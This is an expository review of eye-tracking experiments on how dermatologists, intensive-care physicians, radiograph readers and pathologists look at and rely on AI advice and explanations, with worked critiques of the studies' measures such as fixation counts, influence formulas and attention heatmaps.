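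Poor tracking would make this split hard to measure for most participants. Of the 76 dermatologists, 51 used their own webcams and only 25 wore a dedicated eye tracker. A webcam tracker estimates gaze from ordinary video, so lighting and head movements affect it. The software paused the session if the user's head moved too far, but the researchers still expected lower spatial precision and give no figure for the error. An error of 4 degrees, for example, would shift the estimated gaze by about 4 cm on a screen 60 cm away, which could move it from the lesion to the text. A total fixation count is less sensitive to such errors, but the webcams recorded fewer than half as many fixations as the dedicated tracker, so they may have missed many.

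The gaze analysis also omits much of the webcam data, covering only 353 of the 816 diagnoses that the 51 dermatologists in that group made in each phase. Poor tracking is a likely reason. The analysis includes all 400 diagnoses from the 25 dermatologists in the dedicated tracker group. More than half of the gaze data therefore comes from this group, whose accuracy gain of 2.3 points was not statistically significant by itself.

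In the group recorded with the dedicated tracker, more experienced dermatologists made fewer fixations. The correlation between experience and number of fixations was −0.78 with the plain diagnosis and −0.61 with explanations. In the webcam group, the correlations were −0.40 and 0.37, respectively, and neither was statistically significant. The dedicated tracker result fits an older study without AI by Stephan Dreiseitl and colleagues, which Chanda and colleagues cite. In that study, experts made fewer fixations on skin lesions and diagnosed them more accurately.

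### Difficult lesions and the claim of less fatigue

Chanda and colleagues scored the difficulty of each image by how evenly the dermatologists were split over it, using entropy. If a share $p$ of them chose melanoma, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split in half. If 20 of 25 dermatologists choose melanoma, it is 0.72.

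Harder images attracted slightly more fixations with the plain diagnosis (a correlation of 0.14), but the correlation was only 0.01 with explanations. The separate results for the two groups don't support the idea that explanations made hard lesions easier. With explanations, the correlation was 0.13 in both the webcam group and the dedicated tracker group, and in the tracker group it was 0.11 without them. Combining the groups may have hidden the trend, since the webcam group recorded far fewer fixations and may also have disagreed more over the diagnoses.

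Dermatologists' fixation counts were higher with explanations, including when they disagreed with the AI. The paper says that explanations did not reduce cognitive load and may have redirected it towards understanding the AI's reasons. Yet *Explainable artificial intelligence increases the accuracy and endurance of dermatologists*, a press release from the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ), where the study's lead researchers work, said that explanations reduced effort in difficult cases and led to significantly less fatigue, which the study did not measure.

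### Cognitive load or closer checking

Chanda and colleagues treat a higher fixation count as a sign of cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands, because research links many fixations with uncertainty or with trouble finding a feature. Dermatologists made over a third more fixations when they disagreed with the AI, so by this measure disagreement was mentally demanding.

But a dermatologist who doubts the AI's answer has good reason to look again. Someone who reads "pseudopods", checks the outlined edge, finds none and then inspects the rest of the lesion will make many fixations without being confused. The count also can't show whether disagreement caused the longer inspection. A dermatologist may have looked longer and found a reason to disagree, or an ambiguous lesion may have caused both the longer inspection and the disagreement. The AI's answer was on the screen from the start,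 so the researchers had no earlier diagnosis to compare with the final one.

Checking takes effort, so both interpretations could be partly right. A simpler display would help if the extra fixations come from struggling with the display, but if they come from checking, a display that reduced them might make readers less careful. Chanda and colleagues suggest that an interface could offer further clarification when it detects hesitation or long fixations. This would help a confused reader, but it might also persuade a reader who was right to doubt the AI.

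The location and order of fixations would help show whether readers are checking the AI's explanation or struggling to understand it. A reader who is checking should look from the named feature to the outlined region and then compare it with the rest of the lesion, while one who is struggling should keep returning to the same words. Researchers could also record each reader's diagnosis before showing the AI's answer, to see whether disagreement came before the extra looking.

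Effort also needs its own measure. Researchers could ask dermatologists to rate it after each image, or have them respond to occasional sounds while they work. Slower responses would suggest that the diagnosis took more of their attention. Chanda and colleagues recommend adding questionnaires or asking dermatologists to think aloud. No other group appears to have repeated the gaze experiment yet.

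## Whether gaze on an explanation goes with the right decision

The dermatologists made more fixations when the AI explained its diagnosis, but Chanda and colleagues grouped the gaze data by whether a dermatologist agreed with the AI, not by whether the AI was right. Researchers can only find out whether looking at an explanation helps clinicians tell right advice from wrong if they deliberately include errors in the advice, track the clinicians' eyes and record their decisions. Two experiments did this, one with physicians choosing drug doses and one with clinically trained participants reading chest radiographs.

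Neither experiment tested a saliency heatmap on a medical image. The physicians saw text and charts about a recommended dose, and the radiograph readers could open a card with written hints about where to look. The results therefore can't show how a heatmap affects the way clinicians inspect the tissue under it. They are relevant to the assumption, common to heatmaps and other explanations, that a clinician who sees the AI's reasons will catch more of its mistakes. For that to happen, the explanation has to change where the clinician looks, looking there has to involve checking the advice against the evidence, and that check has to lead to the right decision.

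### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues tracked the gaze of 19 intensive-care physicians in a hospital's simulation suite. Each physician treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. The room contained a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. After assessing the patient, the physician chose hourly doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A large screen by the bed then showed an AI's recommended doses, and the physician kept or changed the original prescription.

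There was no real AI, because the researchers had made up the recommendations. Four were safe and two were unsafe, with an extreme overdose or underdose. The screen also showed four explanations at once:

- how much better the AI rated its dose than the alternatives
- how it expected the change in dose to affect the patient's short-term risk of death
- the five pieces of patient data that had counted most
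- the three past cases that had influenced the AI most during training

The physicians made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Nagendran and colleagues attribute almost all of the difference to the recommendation. Physicians fixated on the explanations an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, not a significant difference. These averages seem to be per explanation. If so, the four explanations together received about 76 of the 258 extra fixations, and the recommendation's share was less than "almost all".

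The counts are useful only for comparing the two conditions. At the normal rate of about four eye movements a second, 962 fixations would take four minutes, but the average scenario lasted only 5.4 minutes, including patient assessment. The software may have split long fixations into several short ones.

The companion paper *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of all 38 physicians who took part, only half of whom had usable gaze data. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the AI's unsafe dose recommendations and 29% of its safe ones if a machine were about to give the doses automatically. The abstract's figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations also counts physicians who only asked for a senior opinion, but the 29% does not.

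Most physicians recognised the unsafe doses without looking significantly more at the explanations. They didn't look significantly more at the chart or the monitor after unsafe advice either, which Festor and colleagues take to mean that the physicians made no visible attempt to work out what was wrong. But the physicians had just assessed the patient and chosen their own dose. Someone who has decided on 100 ml of fluid an hour can tell from memory that 1,000 ml is too much, and an eye tracker won't record that comparison. More physicians might have looked back at the chart if the errors had been less extreme.

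The explanations could also do little to expose the errors. The researchers kept each patient's four explanations the same for the safe and unsafe doses, because varying them would have required more experimental groups. The experiment can therefore show whether physicians turn to explanations when a dose looks wrong, but not whether an explanation that revealed the error would have helped.

### How far advice moves a dose

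A physician can reject a recommended dose and still move part of the way towards it. Nagendran and colleagues measured this with a formula for the influence of advice:

$$\text{influence} = \frac{\text{final dose} - \text{initial dose}}{\text{advised dose} - \text{initial dose}}$$

Suppose a physician first prescribes 100 ml of fluid an hour, the AI advises 300 ml, and the physician settles on 150 ml. The influence is (150 − 100) / (300 − 100) = 0.25, so the physician moved a quarter of the way to the advice. A value of 0 means the physician kept the first dose, and 1 means they adopted the AI's dose.

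Researchers learn more from measuring how much the AI changes a decision than from counting how often physicians agree with it. A physician who had already planned to give 300 ml agrees with an AI that recommends 300 ml, but the AI hasn't changed the decision. Campagner et al. (2026) applied their own influence index to decisions about X-ray and MRI images and found that the AI's influence varied considerably, even though people and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases.

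The formula becomes unstable when the first dose is already close to the advice. If the physician starts at 290 ml, the AI advises 300 ml and the physician ends at 310 ml, the influence is 2, although the dose has hardly changed. The same influence can also affect patients very differently. Moving a quarter of the way towards a safe dose is harmless, but if a physician starts a vasopressor at 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and the AI advises 1.0, an influence of 0.25 more than triples the dose.

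Festor and colleagues found no significant difference between how much safe and unsafe advice influenced physicians' doses, even though physicians stopped the unsafe doses far more often. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. Fluid doses shifted by 40 ml an hour after unsafe advice and 80 after safe advice. Physicians can evidently be swayed by a machine's advice even when they refuse to let it give the dose. Those whom unsafe advice swayed most also tended to ask for a senior opinion, so a colleague might have caught some of these changes on a real ward.

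### Gaze, influence and rated usefulness

Nagendran and colleagues found no strong evidence that the number of fixations correlated with influence, for either drug or either kind of advice. For unsafe advice, they had at most 38 data points, two from each of 19 physicians. Even if all 38 were independent, the true correlation would have to be about 0.44 for an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance. The result is evidence against a strong relationship, but a moderate one could have been missed. The physicians with gaze data were also less experienced than the full group, since 32% of them were senior, compared with 55% of all participants.

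A correlation near zero could also result from two opposite responses. One physician might stare at an unsafe dose because it is alarming, and another because they are considering it. More gaze would go with less influence in the first case and more in the second, and the two would cancel out.

Cao and Huang, in *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, studied people solving spatial reasoning problems and found a strong positive correlation between the share of time participants looked at an AI's suggestion and how often they agreed with it. In the intensive care simulation, however, clinicians looked most at the unsafe recommendations and refused them most often. A long look at the AI's answer therefore can't serve as a general sign of whether someone will accept or reject it.

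People's decisions may also affect where they look. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026), 30 people chose between pairs of AI-generated pictures. They looked about equally at both pictures until roughly the last second, when their gaze moved towards the one they would choose. If people do the same with an AI's suggestion, they will look at it partly because they have already decided to accept it.

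After the simulation, the physicians rated how useful each of the four explanations was, and their ratings did not correlate with the number of fixations on any of them. They gave the explanation based on past cases 1.4 out of 4, and explanations in general 3.2. Yet relative to its size on the screen, they looked at the explanation based on past cases the most, about six times as much as chance would predict. It contained a lot of text, so they may have needed longer to read it.

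In an earlier experiment without eye tracking, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe the same two drugs for patients described on a computer. Ratings were again a poor guide to behaviour, as doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely. Advice with an explanation also influenced prescriptions no more than the AI's advice alone.

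### An evidence card for chest radiographs

The second experiment used an explanation designed to get people to look back at the image. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, asked 26 medical students, 18 resident physicians and 12 attending physicians to decide whether each of 24 chest radiographs showed a pleural effusion. An AI recommendation appeared in a separate area of the screen and was wrong for 6 of the radiographs. The participants didn't know how often the AI would be wrong.

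Half of the participants had a "View evidence" button, which opened a card beside the image. The card named a region to check and a feature to look for there, such as blunting of the costophrenic angle, the normally sharp corner between the diaphragm and the ribs where fluid tends to collect. It gave no heatmap, confidence score or further diagnosis. The other half saw the same screen without the button. These were the results when the advice was wrong:

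| | No card | Card available |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze transitions between AI output and radiograph | 6.04 | 8.52 |
| Transitions per second | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| Time looking at the radiograph | 4.26 s | 5.12 s |
| Wrong advice correctly rejected | 51.2% | 56.5% |

The differences in the number of transitions and in time on the radiograph were statistically significant, but the change in the share of time spent on the radiograph was not. Han and colleagues present the difference in rejections as descriptive only and do not claim that the card improved diagnosis.

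Participants in both groups also looked back and forth more when the advice was wrong than when it was right. They may have sensed the AI's errors, but the same six radiographs had wrong advice for everyone. If those six were harder to interpret, people would have looked at them for longer whatever the advice. Han and colleagues adjusted for a rough rating of difficulty, but they accept that this can't fully separate the effect of wrong advice from the effect of the images.

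The comparison between the card and no card is safer in this respect, because both groups saw the same radiographs with the same advice. But the groups were made up of different people, and the card group had more students (15 of its 28 members, against 11 in the other group), so it may have taken longer partly because it had less experience. However, more of the card group read chest radiographs every day (9, against 5).

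### From explanation to looking

An explanation can only help people who look at it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers hid an attention test inside the explanations. It reports that the vast majority of participants did not read every explanation in detail, although they gave more correct answers after seeing the AI's suggestions.

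Many of Han's participants also seem to have ignored the card. The software counted a trial as checked if the participant zoomed in on the radiograph, inspected part of it or opened the card. Based on the published percentages, the card group checked only 63 of its 168 trials with wrong advice, so participants opened the card in at most 38% of these trials.

This makes the increase in transitions harder to explain. If it came only from trials in which participants opened the card, those trials would need to average between six and seven extra transitions to produce the overall average gain of 2.5. The button itself may have reminded people to check the image even when they didn't click it, or the card group might have looked back and forth more anyway. Comparing trials with the card open and closed would help, although participants probably opened it mostly when they were unsure.

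Explanations can also draw gaze away from the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), 16 hospital shift planners and nurses considered an AI's suggestions for changing a staff schedule. When each suggestion came with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing", the median share of gaze on the suggestions and reasons rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share on the schedule fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. They accepted about the same number of suggestions either way, 4.44 of 6 without reasons and 4.50 with them.

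Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the reasons reduced the need to check the suggestions against the schedule. That would be a benefit if the suggestions were good, but the experiment did not include deliberately bad ones to test whether people still caught them. Judging by gaze alone, people seem to have used the reasons more as a substitute for checking the schedule than as a guide for checking it.

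The wording of the explanations may account for the difference from Han's results. A planner can accept "Reduction of overstaffing" as a complete reason without looking at the schedule, whereas "Check the costophrenic angle" is useful only to someone who then looks at the radiograph. A heatmap falls somewhere between the two, since it points to a place in the image but can also seem to confirm the finding. The experiments don't show that the wording caused the difference, because they also differed in many other ways, including the task and the participants.

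### From looking to checking

Gaze transitions seem a better sign of checking than dwell time, because comparing two things means looking at both. The same seemed true of the dentists who looked back and forth between the AI's findings and the teeth. The card group also made more transitions per second, which suggests that longer trials don't fully explain why they made more transitions overall, although this result was only just significant (P = 0.049).

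The same eye movements can also come from doubt. In the picture-choice experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that people switched between the two pictures 0.38 times a second when they had little confidence in their choice and 0.31 when they were highly confident. The number of switches predicted confidence better than either response time or a combination of all the gaze measures. The card group's extra transitions could therefore mean that the card left people less certain.

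People who doubt a claim often check it. *Show me the evidence* (2026) quotes a participant in a fact-checking experiment who said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". But some people who doubt a claim can't check it usefully. A student who can't recognise an effusion, for example, may keep looking from the word to the image and back and still be in doubt.

A third possibility is that the screen was harder to use with the card. Dividing the average number of transitions by the average rate suggests that trials with wrong advice lasted about 7.8 seconds in the card group and 6.6 seconds in the other. Both groups spent roughly two thirds of that time looking at the radiograph, so the card seems to have lengthened the decision without increasing the share of time spent on the radiograph. Han and colleagues acknowledge that frequent switching may reflect uncertainty, a difficult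 task or the demands of the interface, as well as checking.

The study's areas of interest were too broad to distinguish between these explanations. The whole radiograph counted as one area, so a glance at the collarbone added as much to the total as a glance at the costophrenic angle. The main measure also left out gaze shifts between the card and the radiograph, which would be the most direct sign that someone was following the card's instructions. A separate area around the region named on the card would have shown whether participants looked there and for how long.

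In the intensive care simulation, physicians blinked about twice as often while looking at the AI's output as while looking at the chart, monitor and mannequin (24 times a minute, against 12). People usually blink less when they concentrate, so the physicians may have been looking at the AI screen without concentrating very hard. Their blink rate didn't correlate with how much the advice influenced them either.

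### From checking to the right decision

When the advice was wrong, the card group rejected it in 95 of 168 trials and the other group in 86, a difference of 5.4 percentage points. Even if every trial were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −5 to 16 points, so the card might have had no effect or even a harmful one.

Neither group did much better than someone guessing between two answers. Han and colleagues did not record an answer before the AI's advice appeared, so a wrong answer could mean that the AI misled the participant or that the participant would have misread the radiograph anyway. The reference answers came from a public dataset rather than an independent clinical diagnosis. This part of the experiment used only six radiographs, so one incorrect label would affect a sixth of the results.

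The published percentages also reveal how often participants rejected wrong advice with and without a recorded checking action:

| Trials with wrong advice | Checked and rejected | Checked and accepted | No recorded check, rejected | No recorded check, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No card | 29 | 19 | 57 | 63 |
| Card available | 42 | 21 | 53 | 52 |

Across both groups, participants rejected the wrong advice in 64% of the trials with a recorded check and 49% of those without one. This is the closest the experiment comes to linking checking with the right decision, but it doesn't show that checking caused the rejections. Someone who already doubts the AI will be more likely both to zoom in and to reject the advice, and a more capable reader may do both out of habit. Opening the card also counted as checking for one group only, so the two rows aren't fully comparable.

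The software also recorded these actions rather than gaze, so it would record no check for a participant who studied the radiograph carefully without zooming or opening anything. Some of the 110 rejections without a recorded check probably came from people who had looked at the image and seen that the AI was wrong. In *RelEYEance*, a paper about a monitoring task, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers who judge reliance by outcomes alone may overlook whether people verified the AI's messages. A correct decision can follow a careful check, a lucky guess or a general dislike of AI advice.

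A general dislike of advice would protect people poorly, because it would also lead them to reject correct advice. Han's results show no sign that the card had this effect. When the advice was correct, the card group was, if anything, somewhat more likely to accept it without a recorded check.

The group averages can't show whether the participants who looked more decided better. For example, ten readers without a card might each make 6 transitions, and five of them might reject the wrong advice. Of ten other readers with the card, six might make 6 transitions and reject the advice, while four make 12 transitions out of confusion and accept it. The average number of transitions would be higher with the card (8.4 versus 6), and so would the rejection rate (60% versus 50%), even though all four readers who looked more accepted the wrong advice.

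Han and colleagues could use their own recordings to rule this out. For each of the six radiographs with wrong advice, they could compare the transitions of participants who accepted the advice with those of participants who rejected it. If the participants who rejected it had looked back and forth more, and had looked at the region where fluid would be, the case for the card would be much stronger.

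People may also see a poor explanation and fail to draw the right conclusion from it. Nagendran and colleagues describe the usual reasoning as a series of steps, in which the user receives unsafe advice, sees the explanation, notices something wrong with it and rejects the advice. They suspect that users may not take the last step. Their evidence is an online experiment in which people predicted students' grades before and after seeing an AI's prediction (Shafti, Derks and colleagues, 2022, *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations*). The AI influenced people more when it gave an explanation, but the quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference.

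But people may not have noticed that the poor explanations were flawed, in which case they couldn't have rejected the advice for that reason. Shafti and colleagues created these explanations by showing people the explanation for a different model's prediction of the same grade. Both models had learned from the same data, so the swapped explanation may have looked sensible. A clinician could likewise miss the flaw in a heatmap that marks a plausible part of the lung but does not show what the model relied on.

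People don't always act on their doubts about AI recommendations. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports an experiment in which participants, mostly nurses, trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones on average, but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

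## Pathologists and heatmaps on digital slides

A chest radiograph fits on the screen whole, but a pathologist examining a digital slide sees only a small part of the tissue at full detail and has to choose which parts to enlarge. An AI display can therefore affect which parts the pathologist enlarges, as well as where they look within them.

Laboratories make digital slides by scanning thin, stained slices of tissue. At a common resolution of 0.5 micrometres per pixel, a piece of tissue 15 mm square takes up 30,000 × 30,000 pixels, or 900 million. Thai, Li and colleagues (2025) used a monitor with 3.7 million pixels for *PathoGaze1.0*, a dataset of pathologists' eye movements. Showing the whole piece of tissue at full resolution would take about 244 such screens.

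Pathologists search digital slides by zooming and panning. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Pathologists with NaviPath*, watched six medical professionals search slides for mitoses, which are dividing cells about 10 micrometres across. The participants began with a low-magnification overview, picked a few promising regions, and then enlarged each one.

### From the screen to the slide

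An eye tracker records where someone is looking on the screen, but panning and zooming change which tissue is there. The software therefore also has to record the viewport, the rectangle of the slide currently on display. If the viewport begins at slide position $x_{\text{viewport}}$ and shows $w_{\text{viewport}}$ slide pixels in a window $w_{\text{window}}$ screen pixels wide, the horizontal position of the gaze on the slide is

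$$x_{\text{slide}} = x_{\text{viewport}} + \frac{w_{\text{viewport}}}{w_{\text{window}}}\, x_{\text{screen}}$$

Suppose a window 2,560 pixels wide shows 10,240 slide pixels, starting at horizontal position 20,000. Each screen pixel then covers four slide pixels, so gaze at horizontal screen position 1,000 falls on slide position 24,000. If the pathologist pans 5,000 slide pixels to the right without moving their eyes, their gaze falls on position 29,000. The vertical position is calculated the same way.

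The two recordings also have to match in time. In *Zoom behavior during visual search modulates pupil diameter*, Brunyé and colleagues recorded gaze 250 times a second but the viewer's position only about 10 times a second. Thai and colleagues filled such gaps by assuming steady movement between log entries.

Any eye-tracking error covers more tissue when the pathologist zooms out. In the first of the two PathoGaze experiments, the average error was about 1 degree, or roughly 50 screen pixels. At full magnification, that is 12 micrometres on the slide, about the size of a cell. If each screen pixel is 16 slide pixels wide, the same error is 0.2 mm, enough to shift a recorded fixation off a small tumour deposit.

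Some researchers use the navigation record instead of an eye tracker, as *Visual attention analysis of pathologists examining whole slide images of Prostate cancer* (2022) did. The record shows that a region was on the screen at a certain magnification, but not that the pathologist looked at it. It is least informative at the overview stage, when most of the slide is on the screen at once.

### How multiple-instance learning produces a heatmap

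Like the classifiers behind most heatmaps of chest radiographs, many slide classifiers learn without outlines, from a single label per slide such as "metastasis" or "benign". Multiple-instance learning makes this possible by treating the slide as a collection of small images that share one label. Allen, Breen and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Instance Learning for the Detection of Lymph Node and Omental Metastases*, used a version with attention to detect ovarian cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes or the omentum, a fatty sheet in the abdomen. It works as follows:

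1. The software separates the tissue from the blank background and cuts it into square patches, each about a quarter of a millimetre wide.
2. A network that has already learned from over 100 million tissue images converts each patch $k$ into a list of numbers, $h_k$, describing its appearance.
3. An attention layer gives each patch a weight $a_k$ between 0 and 1. The weights for the whole slide add up to 1.
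4. The software multiplies each patch's numbers by its weight and adds up the results, giving one description of the slide: $z = \sum_k a_k h_k$.
5. A final layer converts $z$ into the probabilities of "metastasis" and "benign".

The attention heatmap colours each patch according to its weight. Training adjusts these weights only to predict the slide's label correctly, using no annotations of where the tumour is.

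A high weight means that a patch has a large share in the description of the slide, but it doesn't show which diagnosis the patch supports. If the final layer simply adds up the evidence, each patch contributes its weight multiplied by its own evidence for metastasis, which is negative if the patch looks benign. A slide with four patches might give these results:

| Patch | Weight | Evidence for metastasis | Contribution |
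|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 0.2 | +10 | +2.0 |
| Normal lymph-node tissue | 0.6 | −1 | −0.6 |
| Two other patches | 0.1 each | 0 | 0 |

The total is +1.4, so the model correctly detects a metastasis. But the hottest patch on the heatmap is the normal tissue, which lowered the total. Grad-CAM would leave such a region blank, but an attention heatmap can colour it red. Because the weights add up to 1 on every slide, some patches have the highest weights even on a slide with no tumour.

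### Hot colours on tissue without tumour

Allen and colleagues' model classified every lymph-node slide in the test set correctly and had a balanced accuracy of 98% for the omentum. But when two pathologists on the team examined a sample of the heatmaps, they found that the model generally gave more weight to background lymph-node tissue than to the metastases. In the omentum, it gave more weight to fatty and fibrous tissue and the channels inside lymphatic and blood vessels.

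Allen and colleagues suggest that the model may have detected changes that a tumour causes in the surrounding tissue, such as inflammation, but accept that insufficient training or bias could also be responsible. A third possibility is that some of the hot patches counted towards "benign", as in the example above. A map of each patch's contribution, instead of its weight, would help distinguish these explanations. The pathologists gave no counts, so it's unclear how often the maps missed the tumour or by how much.

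A pathologist who used such a map to check the AI would look at the hottest area and find no cancer there, even though the AI was right. They might then reject a correct answer, or learn to ignore the map. The map would also have been a poor safeguard against the model's mistakes. The combined model missed metastases on two omental slides, and on both the deposits were at most 0.1 mm across and lay in areas of low attention.

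Other slide heatmaps use the same colours for something else. *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath* (2020) describes a heatmap that shows the density of mitoses the AI detected, with red marking areas where it found many. Pathologists therefore need to know how the software made a heatmap before they can interpret it.

### What pathologists miss without AI

The PathoGaze dataset records how pathologists search slides without AI marks. Eleven pathologists from one hospital department made 1,140 readings of 397 lymph-node slides from breast cancer patients. A reading took about a minute on average.

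In the first experiment, ten of the pathologists read the same 60 slides. They correctly diagnosed all the benign slides and 94.7% of those with metastases larger than 2 mm. But they recognised only 41.2% of metastases between 0.2 and 2 mm, and 10% of smaller deposits. That works out to about 183 missed tumours, 147 of them in the middle group.

*Analyzing the Sources of Error in Visual Search of Whole Slide Images* (Thai, Ling and colleagues, 2025) used gaze to classify the misses in what appears to be the same experiment. It reports an average miss rate of 46.1%, higher than the 41% implied by the dataset paper. It classes 67.5% of the misses as search errors, in which the pathologist never fixated on the tumour, 11.7% as recognition errors and 20.4% as decision errors. In the older research on lung nodules, by contrast, readers had looked at most of the nodules they missed.

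Some of these search errors may not be failures to look in the right place. A small eye-tracking error could record a fixation on a tiny deposit as just outside it, and a pathologist may notice something without looking straight at it. The category also combines two problems that need different solutions. In one, the tumour is on the screen at a useful magnification but the pathologist doesn't look at it. In the other, which the dataset paper calls a navigation error, the pathologist never brings the tumour onto the screen or doesn't enlarge it enough to see it.

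Zooming more doesn't seem to improve accuracy. Residents zoomed about twice as often as their more experienced colleagues (34.9 times per slide, compared with 17.2) and tended to use higher magnification. Longer viewing was associated with higher accuracy in every group except the residents, for whom it was associated with lower accuracy. Perhaps they spent longest on the slides that confused them.

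### What an overlay could gain and what it could cost

If most misses are search errors, an overlay that points to the tumour could prevent many of them. Ten pathologists each read 45 slides with tumour, for a total of 450 readings. They missed the tumour in 46.1% of these, or about 207, and 140 of those misses were search errors. In the other 310 readings, they presumably looked at the tumour, and they recognised it in 243 (78%). If an overlay had led them to the tumour in the 140 search errors and they had recognised the same share, they would have found about 110 more, and the miss rate would have fallen from 46% to about 22%.

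This estimate is optimistic because the tumours nobody looked at were probably smaller and harder to recognise than the others, and a real AI would leave some of them unmarked. An attention heatmap like Allen and colleagues' might not highlight the tumour at all.

The main risk is that pathologists would search less of the slide. *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath* describes its heatmap as a "screening tool" that helps pathologists filter out unrelated areas. This saves time, but pathologists may never view those areas at a magnification that would reveal a tumour. The two metastases that Allen and colleagues' model missed were very small, the kind that pathologists most often miss unaided. If other models fail in the same way, the metastases they miss will be the ones that pathologists are least likely to catch.

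Without AI, the ten pathologists made no false reports on benign slides, so marks on those slides could not have made them more accurate. The marks might have saved them time, but might also have led to false alarms.

### Navigation with AI but without eye tracking

No published study seems to have tracked pathologists' gaze while they viewed a slide with an AI overlay, so the benefits and drawbacks of overlays remain untested by this direct method. Thai and colleagues' dataset paper lists 12 earlier gaze studies in digital pathology and describes none of them as showing readers an AI overlay. Most compared readers with different levels of experience, looked for the causes of errors or collected gaze data to train AI models. In one of these studies, Kimeswenger and colleagues compared the regions that pathologists and neural networks used to recognise a skin cancer, and concluded that the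 two relied on different patterns.

The closest experiment is Gu and colleagues' test of NaviPath, in which 15 medical professionals searched for mitoses. NaviPath recommends regions at three levels, from a broad area at low magnification down to a single cell. At high magnification, markers at the edge of the screen let users jump to the next recommendation without panning. Users can also adjust its criteria for choosing regions.

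With NaviPath, participants saw more than twice as many mitoses per unit of time as when navigating by hand. Their precision (the share of reported mitoses that were real) and recall (sensitivity) both improved significantly. On average, they also beat the AI by about a fifth on both measures, so they were not simply copying its answers.

That is encouraging, but overall recall could rise even if participants missed more of the mitoses that NaviPath didn't recommend. Gu and colleagues also found that navigation became more consistent, which they regard as a benefit. Consistency would help if everyone visited the right places, but if the AI sends every pathologist to the same regions, a second pathologist will be less likely to find what the first one missed.

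Highlighting suspicious areas also seems to help pathologists find breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes. Allen and colleagues report that, in a study by Ratamero and colleagues, it raised sensitivity from 74.5% to 93.5% and made reading much faster. This fits the idea that many unaided misses are search errors. However, pathologists could also see from a highlight that the AI had rated the tissue as suspicious, which may have changed their judgement of tissue they would have looked at anyway.

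*Ambient, real-time digitization and datafication of glass slide microscopy towards AI-at-the-microscope* (Maira, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) presents HistoCAM, a camera system that records which parts of a glass slide a pathologist views, at what magnification and for how long. Researchers could now compare these records from ordinary microscope work with and without AI to see whether pathologists skip more of the slide when they have help. They would still need an eye tracker to see what pathologists looked at within each view.

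### Wrong advice about the share of tumour cells

Experiments that don't track gaze can at least show whether pathologists accept wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in an image. Laboratories need this figure because genetic tests can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts judged 20 images without AI, then the same 20 with it at least two weeks later. They had a 10-second countdown for half of the images in each round.

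The AI display showed a predicted percentage, example images meant to explain the prediction, and marks on the cells that the AI had detected. Because all three appeared together, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the marks. The test images were small extracts rather than whole slides, so the experiment tested judgement more than search.

With the AI, the mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with time pressure. But Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the expert had crossed that line to agree with the AI. The change corrected an error in 29 of these cases and introduced one in 38.

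Those 38 cases produced the 7% rate of automation bias that the group first published in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024). The 7% is a share of all the estimates made with AI, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap* (Casu, 2026) wrongly describes it as 7 out of every 100 cases in which the pathologist was initially right. If the AI had been on the wrong side of 25% for five of the 20 images, for example, experts would have had at most 140 chances to be misled, and would have changed a right answer to a wrong one in at least 27% of them.

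On the other hand, the AI may not have caused all 38 changes, because people don't always give the same answer twice. When eight of the PathoGaze pathologists saw some of the same slides a year later, still without AI, they changed their diagnosis in 13 of 70 cases. An estimate of 24% can easily become 26% on a second look. A control group that judged the images twice without AI would show how many such changes to expect.

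The same problem affects the measure of how far the AI influenced each estimate. For a first estimate $I$, AI advice $A$ and final estimate $F$, Rosbach and colleagues calculated

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{|F - I|}{|F - A| + |F - I|}$$

If an expert first says 40%, the AI says 60% and the expert ends at 50%, reliance is 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. If the expert instead moves away from the advice and ends at 30%, reliance is still positive, at 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25, because any change counts as some reliance on the AI. The formula used in the intensive care simulation would give a negative value in the second case.

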